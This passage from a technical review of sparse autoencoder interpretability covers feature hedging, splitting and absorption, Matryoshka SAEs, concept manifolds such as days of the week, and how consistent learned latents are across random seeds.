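A language model almost certainly has more concepts than an SAE has latents, and most concepts correlate with others. Chanin and colleagues therefore expect hedging to be the norm, although Mueller and colleagues report high disentanglement scores in a study of four concepts. To measure hedging, Chanin's team took trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents to each and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. The team measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned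 by the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected from noise. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

In one case, the single added latent came to fire on style sheets in the code of web pages. Among the old latents, the one that lost the most was the one that fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. Steering with that latent before the addition would have added some of the "style sheet" concept along with "rel".

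Wider SAEs show milder hedging, but they have more room for merged latents. They also show more feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that SAEs mix correlated concepts when too few or too many latents are active, and that too few are active in most of the SAEs that researchers use.

### Taking latents apart

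Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for merged latents in an SAE with 49,152 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's decoder directions instead of on language model activations. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each direction from a few of its own 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, using about four on average.

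The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, far more than one would expect if the directions were unrelated. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. But the 45% that the meta-latents leave unexplained could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

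To test whether the parts made sense, the team had GPT-4o-mini describe the latents and the meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of one latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options came from random latents, so the test shows that the parts are relevant to the whole, but not that they are a complete or unique list.

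Many meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Leask and colleagues take this as evidence that large SAEs combine concepts that small ones represent separately. For example, a small SAE might have six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and would represent a blue square with one active latent instead of two.

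### Does the model use the parts or the whole?

These decompositions are good evidence that many decoder directions are partly sums of simpler ones. The meta-SAE can't be used to test whether the language model uses the simpler ones, because it works only with the decoder directions.

Suppose the Einstein latent adds 1 along each of three orthogonal directions, for "German", "scientist" and "famous". A neuron in a later layer might compute

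ReLU(German + scientist + famous − 2)

The neuron outputs 1 when all three are present and 0 when only one or two are. Einstein is therefore a single unit for this neuron, even though the latent's direction is a sum. Another neuron might use only the "German" direction to make German place names more likely. One model could contain both neurons, and ablating the Einstein latent would affect both.

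An SAE may also learn only combinations of concepts that the model uses separately. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical model that represents red and blue squares and circles and uses colour and shape separately in its later layers. An SAE with four latents would learn the four combinations of colour and shape, because each input then needs one active latent instead of two. The post distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the structure of the data, from features of the model, which the model's computations use.

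A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* objected that one could in principle discover from the activations alone that this space splits into colour and shape. The reply was that finding such a structure does not show that the model uses it, with the concession that this is not a decisive argument against studying activations. For the same reason, finding structure with a meta-SAE does not show that the model uses that structure.

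Interventions can help test whether later layers treat a combination of concepts specially. If adding "German", "scientist" and "famous" one at a time produces effects that sum to the effect of adding all three together, later layers are not treating the combination specially. For the neuron above, the separate effects are all 0 but the joint effect is 1. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists, and recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

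### Penalising latents that are easy to rebuild

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tries to prevent blending by training the main SAE and a meta-SAE in turns. The main SAE's loss includes a penalty for each latent:

p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, d̂ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a poor one, so it pushes the main SAE towards directions that the meta-SAE can't easily build from shared parts. Levinson grants that a latent like the one for Einstein may still be worth keeping in the dictionary, but the penalty doesn't distinguish useful combinations from unwanted ones.

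These are the results for SAEs with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 Large:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute correlation between the firing of two latents | 0.00227 | 0.00210 |
| Label score, from −1 to 1 with chance at 0 | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Increase in the language model's loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The correlation fell by 7.5% and the label score rose by 7.6%, while the reconstruction error grew by 9.3%. The penalty's effect on correlation may be smaller than 7.5%, because four other ordinary SAEs had an average correlation of about 0.00215, and the penalty lowered the correlation by only about 2% compared with those. Even correlations this close to zero are compatible with a great deal of blending.

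The label score measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to tell a real example from one in which random words replace those that most activate the latent. The score improved in 51.6% of matched pairs of latents, so the average gain did not come from a broad improvement. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the label score rose by 8.6%, but Levinson had not fully trained those SAEs and the correlation results were mixed. A heavier penalty increased the correlations on both models.

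The penalty can separate meanings that an ordinary SAE combines in one latent. In Gemma, the ordinary SAE had one latent for "cookies", covering both baking and web browsers. The penalised SAE had one latent for the food and two for the browser sense. In GPT-2 Large, the ordinary SAE had a single latent for "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too", and the penalised SAE separated the two uses. Levinson did not steer with the new latents, so it is unknown whether they affect the output more selectively than the original ones.

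### Clean labels on blended latents

The blended latent for "too" had a label score of 0.73, although its label covered only the sense of excess. The two latents that replaced it scored 0.68 and 0.17. A blended latent can therefore get a clear label and a high score even when the label omits one of its concepts.

Lists of the strongest activations make it easier to mistake a merged latent for a single concept. Suppose a latent for "blue" and "square" activates at 1.41 on blue squares and at 0.71 on blue circles and red squares. The top of its list would contain only blue squares, so a reader would have no reason to suspect two concepts. Label scores are not a strong test of the directions either, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random directions scored almost as well as trained ones.

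Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use a stricter test, in which they change one attribute of an input and check whether the matching latents respond. They tested two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, so their results may not carry over to language models. For each attribute that people had annotated, such as a striped breast on a bird, they searched for up to three latents that together fired on the images showing it. An image editor then produced pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, for example by changing a bird's breast from plain to spotted or removing an umbrella from a scene. After checking, the team had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes.

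Their score is high if, after an image is edited, the latents for an added attribute switch on and those for a removed attribute switch off. Trained SAEs scored well above untrained ones, which were close to zero. Because the team edited the images and not the latents, this is evidence about what makes a latent fire, but it doesn't show what the latent does to the model's output.

Latents that matched the annotations well did not always respond well to the edits. In TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, while the response peaked in much smaller SAEs and then fell sharply. One likely reason is that some latents track things that merely accompany the attribute. For example, the four images that most strongly activated one SAE's best-matching latent for "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one had no visible ball.

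Klotz and colleagues also checked the latents matched to attributes that the edits were supposed to leave unchanged. These latents still switched on or off in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes. The team considers these rates low, but 21% is high if each group of latents is supposed to track a single attribute. Imperfect edits may explain some of the switching, since reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

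## Can one concept be spread over several latents?

Klotz and colleagues allowed up to three latents for each attribute, but a single concept can be spread over many more. Adding latents to an SAE often spreads it further. The sparsity penalty is again a large part of the reason, because the penalty is lower when one specific latent replaces a general latent and a latent for the details.

### Feature splitting

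A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one might have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the general concept is then represented only as a part of each specific latent's decoder direction.

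Suppose the activation for a comma is g + c, where g and c are orthogonal unit vectors, g stands for punctuation, and c for whatever distinguishes commas from other marks. A single latent with the direction (g + c)/√2 can reconstruct the comma. If full stops get a latent of the same kind, the two decoder directions share g and have a cosine of 0.5. In this example, the cosine would show that punctuation is split across two latents, even though the correlation between their activations would not.

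Ablating the comma latent would remove the concept of punctuation from commas but leave it in full stops. Ablating the whole concept requires finding every latent that represents part of it, and a large SAE may have many. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask's team that when an SAE doubled in size, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

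In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the concept "starts with L" was split between two latents in Gemma Scope, the set of SAEs that Google released for Gemma 2. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They scored it by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent by less than 0.01. For "N", extra latents made little difference, so that letter had not split.

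### Why absorption lowers the loss

In feature absorption, the latent for a general concept remains but fails to fire on some inputs where the concept is present. Chanin and colleagues named the effect and proved that the L1 penalty favours it whenever one concept entails another. In their example, being the token "short" entails starting with S.

Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", again orthogonal and of length 1. Ignoring everything else about the tokens, "short" has the activation a + b, and other words with S have the activation a. Now take two latents that depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

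z₁ = ReLU((a − δb) · x)

z₂ = ReLU(b · x)

x̂ = z₁a + z₂(b + δa)

With δ = 0, there is one latent per concept. As δ grows, the "short" latent takes on more of the direction for S, and the S latent fires less on "short". For any other word with S, the code is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is a, as it should be. For "short", the code is (1 − δ, 1), and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)a + b + δa = a + b

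The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, but the L1 penalty on "short" is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1 at δ = 1. At δ = 1, only one latent is active instead of two. Part of the reduction comes from the second latent's longer decoder direction. If every decoder direction must have length 1, as in many SAEs, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41), so full absorption (δ = 1) still gives the lowest penalty.

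Merging a colour with a shape lowers the sparsity penalty only if the two often occur together. Absorption can lower it however rare the word is. "Short", for example, always begins with S, so its latent can include the direction for S without making the reconstruction worse.

After absorption, correlations between latents also fail to show the entailment. Suppose 10% of tokens have the general concept and a fifth of those also have the specific one. The correlation between the two concepts is 0.43. After full absorption, one latent fires on 8% of tokens and the other on a different 2%, so the latents look almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. Ablation would mislead too, because the S latent is already at zero on "short" and ablating it there changes nothing.

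Chanin and colleagues tested this argument by training SAEs on artificial data with four orthogonal directions. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one concept (the specific one) occurred only with another (the general one), that pair showed absorption and the other two were unaffected. Absorption was partial when the general concept varied in strength. The general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both concepts were at full strength, and didn't fire when the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require strict entailment.

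A strong enough sparsity penalty can instead remove the specific latents. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family such as fruit, with k specific members active at once, each having a distinctive part of size α. Keeping only the shared direction adds kα² to the error but uses k − 1 fewer active latents. This lowers the total loss when the sparsity weight λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.375 for three members and α = 0.5. *HiPACE* calls this absorption too, although here the general concept absorbs the specific ones.

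### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues used first letters to measure absorption in language models because the correct answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word, which the model usually gets right. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction of the model's activations. They compared the probe with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

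None of the Gemma Scope SAEs tested, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, matched the probes in this comparison. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. In SAEs with many active latents, they missed fewer right words but fired on more wrong ones.

One latent at layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Another latent, which fires on variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent usually does. It therefore added about as much of the S direction as the S latent usually does. Absorption can be hard to spot in a list of cosines, because 0.12 is far smaller than the 0.71 expected from the equal mixture in the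 proof.

The team then ablated latents one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, and ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After the team removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model was getting the letter from the absorbed part of the latent, not from the rest of the word's meaning.

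The absorption rate generalises this test. A token counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, none of the letter's main latents activate, and one other latent that overlaps with the probe has by far the largest ablation effect. The rate is the share of correctly classified tokens that are absorbed. It rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. Absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the letter, so it probably underestimates the problem for first letters. But first letters may be an unusually bad case, because every token's identity determines its first letter and any latent for a single word could absorb it.

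In another experiment, the team switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and activated the latent for a random one. In the best SAEs, this often changed the model's answer, but the effect was complete for some words and absent for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption also occurs with concepts other than spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, Lily and Sue each had their own latent, and the latent corresponding to the original one no longer fired on either name.

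Their remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It arranges the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from a term that keeps latents from dying, the loss is

L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. For Gemma 2 2B, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes later. If the S latent were silent on "short", the first group's reconstruction would lack the direction a, which would add 1 to the loss in the earlier example. The "short" latent can't make up for this because it is not in the group. If both latents were in the first group, however, absorption would be as attractive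 as before.

Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with a BatchTopK SAE of the same size, with 40 latents active per token on average:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The improvement is large relative to the two percentage points of variance lost, though training took about 50% longer. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, also found less splitting and absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK ones, this time on GPT-2 Small. Their own design, in which a latent can fire only if its assigned parent fires, did about as well as the Matryoshka SAEs.

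A weaker form of absorption remains. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six SAE designs on image representations. If "tennis racket" entails "tennis", the tennis latent should fire whenever the racket latent does, and should fire more strongly when the racket latent does. Matryoshka SAEs were better than ordinary ones at keeping the general latent active when the specific one was. But when both were active, the general latent still tended to be weaker when the specific one was stronger.

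Forcing latents to fire together does not make their concepts related. Grandien and colleagues tested H-SAE, a design with a built-in hierarchy of general and specific latents, and found that the supposedly specific latents were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning. Cao and colleagues found a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that was active every time a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. The usual test would therefore classify party names as a kind of time expression. But the time latent was only weakly active on the party names, and its decoder direction was poorly aligned with the direction a probe found for them. Cao and colleagues therefore require both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to align with the child concept.

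### Concepts that are not single directions

Splitting and absorption depart from an ideal in which each concept has one direction and one latent. Some concepts, however, have no single direction. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found the same in Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They call such curves and surfaces manifolds.

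If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), two directions are enough to describe them, because the circle lies in a plane. Latent activations can't be negative, so an SAE using these directions would need four latents, one for each end of each axis. Most days would then activate two latents, and the L1 penalty would average 1.27. An SAE with a separate latent for each day would activate only one at a time, with a penalty of 1. The L1 penalty therefore favours spreading the concept over seven latents, even though two numbers can describe it.

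The seven latents would be easy to label, but steering with them could go wrong. Adding Tuesday's direction, (0.62, 0.78), to an activation for Monday gives (1.62, 0.78), which is halfway between the two days in angle and 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. Turning Monday into Tuesday also requires lowering the Monday latent. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single latents is often unreliable.

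They studied nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including colours, temperatures, ages and years. To test whether the model uses these shapes, they moved activations step by step between the average positions of neighbouring values, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the matching words changed smoothly. This is causal evidence that the model uses the shapes, but the experiment did not test any latents.

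Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE could represent such a shape. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space around the shape. In shattering, each region of the shape has its own latents. In dilution, which falls between the two, many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape. On artificial data with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs moved from shattering to capture to dilution as the number of active latents increased.

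The team trained SAEs of five designs, including Matryoshka, on Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each concept, they added latents one by one and measured how much of the concept's shape the group could reconstruct. Averaged over concepts and designs, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so the SAEs had not captured the shapes in compact groups of latents. For years, for example, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade.

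If no single latent stands for "year", the group that represents it might be found by measuring how latents relate to one another. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on nine latents chosen with the help of labels, three each for colours, days and temperature. The probability that one latent is active given that another is sorted them into the right groups, and so did an Ising model, but the cosine between decoder directions and the ordinary correlation between activations did not. The Ising model estimates how strongly each pair of latents promotes or suppresses joint firing, after accounting for their individual firing rates and the other latents. A strong negative link can be as informative as a positive one, because latents for different parts of the same curve exclude each other. The test was small, and the team describes this kind of grouping as a workaround, since latents that respond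 to several concepts blur the groups.

### Can a curve use up the dictionary?

A circle has no natural number of pieces, so an SAE can split it among many latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen, with each latent covering a shorter arc. If this happens in language models, an SAE might reduce its loss more by dividing a common curve among more latents than by learning a latent for a rare concept.

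Their model treats training as allocating latents among concepts. Suppose the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and its loss falls as 1/n^β when it is given n latents. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many concepts. In a simulation in which only the most common concept was a manifold and its loss fell slowly, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million concepts and used nearly all its other latents on the manifold.

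The same paper provides the best evidence against this worry. Every point on a circle represents a concept at the same strength, but real concepts can be weakly or strongly present. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

A likely reason is that a ReLU latent can cover a short arc only by having a high threshold. A latent that fires only within 26 degrees of its direction at strength 1 needs a threshold of 0.9, so it would never fire at strength 0.5. The experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which both have such thresholds. In a TopK SAE, only the k most active latents fire, and which ones these are can depend on direction alone. The reassuring result may therefore not apply to TopK SAEs.

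Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded decoder directions in Gemma Scope. The closest neighbours were more similar than chance predicts, but few had cosines near 1. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined, those neighbours did not fire once in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. This is evidence against very fine division of a concept, but it doesn't rule out coarser division. Latents evenly spaced around a circle have neighbours with a cosine of 0.97 only when there are about 26 of them. Seven latents for the days of the week would have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours, so this search would miss them. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way.

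### When is a split a fault?

Chanin and colleagues do not think splitting is necessarily a problem. The latents for "l" and "L" are both easy to identify, and whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the purpose. On this view, a larger SAE gives a more detailed but equally valid description. Bussmann and colleagues object that the model may use the general concept. If a later layer responds to punctuation of any kind, an SAE with latents only for commas, full stops and question marks has no single latent for what that layer responds to.

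The same two latents can count as one concept or two, depending on which effects one measures. In the first-letter prompts, the correct answer is a capital "L" for both "lion" and "Lion", so replacing one latent with the other should make no difference, and for that task they are two pieces of one concept. If the task were to copy the word exactly, the swap should change the output, and the two latents would stand for different concepts. Anyone making a causal claim about a split latent therefore needs to state which outputs it covers and test whether the pieces are interchangeable for those outputs.

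The same applies to the days of the week. "Tuesday" is a valid concept, and a latent for it is enough to explain why the model writes the word. But if the model uses the positions of the days around the circle to work out which day comes two days after Tuesday, explaining that calculation requires the whole group of latents and the plane in which they lie.

Absorption is harder to defend as a finer description. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" isn't a concept anyone would choose, and the exceptions depend on which words happened to get their own latents. One could still recover the full concept by adding the absorbing latents to the group. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might help to reveal hierarchies, because it leaves a mismatch between encoder and decoder. In the proof, the S latent's encoder subtracts the direction for "short" but its decoder does not. Until someone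 finds the whole group, though, the general latent is an unreliable detector, even though its strongest examples all look right. That matters little for spelling, but Chanin and colleagues warn that it would matter a great deal for a latent meant to detect deception.

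## Would another autoencoder find the same latents?

Another training run might give different words their own latents, which would leave different gaps in the latent for "starts with S". If two SAEs reconstruct the same activations equally well but divide them into different latents, the division depends partly on the SAE's size, design or random starting weights. Anyone who ablates a latent and concludes that the model uses the latent's concept would then have to show that a different SAE would lead to the same conclusion.

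### Stitching two autoencoders together

Leask and colleagues, who built the meta-SAE, also compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents between them, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so one can add a term from a larger SAE to a smaller one's sum and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and the sum now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

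Trying every combination would take far too long, so the team classed a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. When they compared the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents were novel. Adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, because they captured information it had missed entirely. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The number of novel latents depends on the threshold, which the team set by inspection and lowered to 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

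SAEs of the same size agreed much better. In GPT-2 Small, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 in another SAE of equal size. Later studies of larger SAEs and other designs found much less agreement.

### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

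Only 42% of latents were shared between training runs for TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The shared latents matched too closely for chance to explain. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some of these had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. A researcher with a single SAE could therefore explain a sensible latent that the next training run would not produce.

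Size and design account for much of the difference from the 94% in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in SAEs with more latents, and more overlap in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which Leask and colleagues also used. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share of latents with a match across seeds fell from 92% in SAEs with 512 latents to 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768. Shared starting weights can also inflate measured agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, to shared initialisation.

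Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They matched the latents of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of 0.80 between partners. This conflicts less with the 42% than it seems to, because it is an average cosine, not a share of latents. The average would also be 0.80 if 70% of latents had a partner at 0.97 and the rest had one at 0.40. The team also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and their SAEs had half as many latents. The average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent.

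In this study, TopK SAEs were more consistent than L1 SAEs, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found. A likely reason is that many latents in Song's L1 SAEs rarely fired, which lowered their average consistency.

### Which latents come back?

To estimate how often each latent reappears across seeds, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing randomly chosen unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many to make up for their lower firing rate. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. With an L1 penalty and similar sparsity, 81% of latents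 were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

Latents that change from run to run still span roughly the same subspace. If several concepts lie in one plane, many sets of directions describe the plane about equally well, and the random seed determines which set the SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 directions, 20 of them confined to a plane. The 80 directions outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. For a concept such as the day of the week, different runs may therefore find the same plane but not the same latents within it.

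In the same study, the share of stable latents collapsed when SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, although many latents still got high label scores. Retraining with another seed can therefore reveal a problem that doesn't show up in label scores.

Unstable latents have weak effects on average, but some have the strongest effects of all. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions. Researchers often use such rankings to decide which latents to study. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

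The cause is a few enormous activation values, which put 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations along a single direction. If that direction is (1, 0), one latent that points along it can reconstruct it with an activation of 1. Two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can too, with activations of 0.83 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK doesn't penalise the size of activations, so if there is a spare slot for the second latent, both solutions have the same loss. Many other sets of latents would also work, and each seed produces a different one.

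Ablating one of the two latents leaves (0.5, −0.67). This activation has a large sideways component that the original did not, and the model's predictions get worse. In four models, removing only the sideways part of each top latent reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. A large ablation effect can therefore come from how an SAE splits a direction rather than from a concept the model relies on.

An L1 penalty favours the single latent, because its penalty is 1, compared with 1.67 for the alternative. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of recurring latents among GPT-2's top 50 from 6% to 95%. Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction, which raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where the direction is less dominant, had shares of 87% and 92% without any remedy.

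Orthogonality is a poor guide to which latents will recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents with close neighbours in decoder space were more stable across seeds than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. In their TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable latent has closer neighbours than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. The stable latent's match in the other SAE also tends to fire on the same tokens, so the match is not just one of many similar directions in a crowded region. If anything, a low cosine with every other latent is a reason to retrain the SAE and check whether the latent recurs.

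### When low coherence guarantees a unique code

There is one result in which low cosines do help. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. If a code reconstructs an activation exactly and has k active latents, no other code with k or fewer active latents can do the same, provided that

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

To see why, suppose that two different codes, each with at most k active latents, gave the same reconstruction. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2k decoder directions that adds up to zero. The dot product of this sum with the direction whose coefficient, c, is largest in absolute value must also be zero. If all directions have length 1, this direction contributes c to the dot product, and each of the others contributes at most μ|c| in absolute value. The others can cancel c only if (2k − 1)μ is at least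 1, which contradicts the condition.

For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that μ is at least 0.0205. The guarantee therefore covers at most 24 active latents, and only if the directions are as spread out as possible. With random directions, whose closest pair has a cosine of about 0.13, the limit falls to 4. A single pair with a cosine of 0.5 reduces it to 1. Many SAEs have 40 or more active latents per token, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Their codes could still be unique, because the guarantee assumes the worst possible combination of directions.

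This result assumes a fixed dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem under which the dictionary is also unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, a different reconstruction for every sparse code, and enough varied examples. For 16 latents with three active at a time, it uses 940,800 examples. On artificial data of this kind, TopK SAEs reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the true directions using only 50,000. But SAEs never reconstruct a language model's activations exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary there.

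### Stable directions, unstable codes

Two SAEs could learn the same dictionary and still activate different latents on the same text. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen with some dictionaries (their Theorem 3.2). For example, a dictionary could have four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first plus 3 times the second, but it is also about 2.24 times the third plus 2.24 times the fourth. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so one SAE could use the first pair and another the second. If the four latents had labels, the two SAEs would give different explanations of the same activation.

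The team chose a dictionary with very similar directions in order to prove the theorem, so it shows that a stable dictionary is not enough, but not that real dictionaries behave this way. They then look for a condition that rules the problem out. The restricted isometry property requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with few active latents. It means that a reconstruction is about as long as its code, so that different codes can't have nearly the same reconstruction. In the example, activations of 1 and −1 on the first and third latents give ‖z‖² = 2 but ‖Dz‖² of only about 0.21, so δ would have to be about 0.89. For orthogonal directions, it would be 0.

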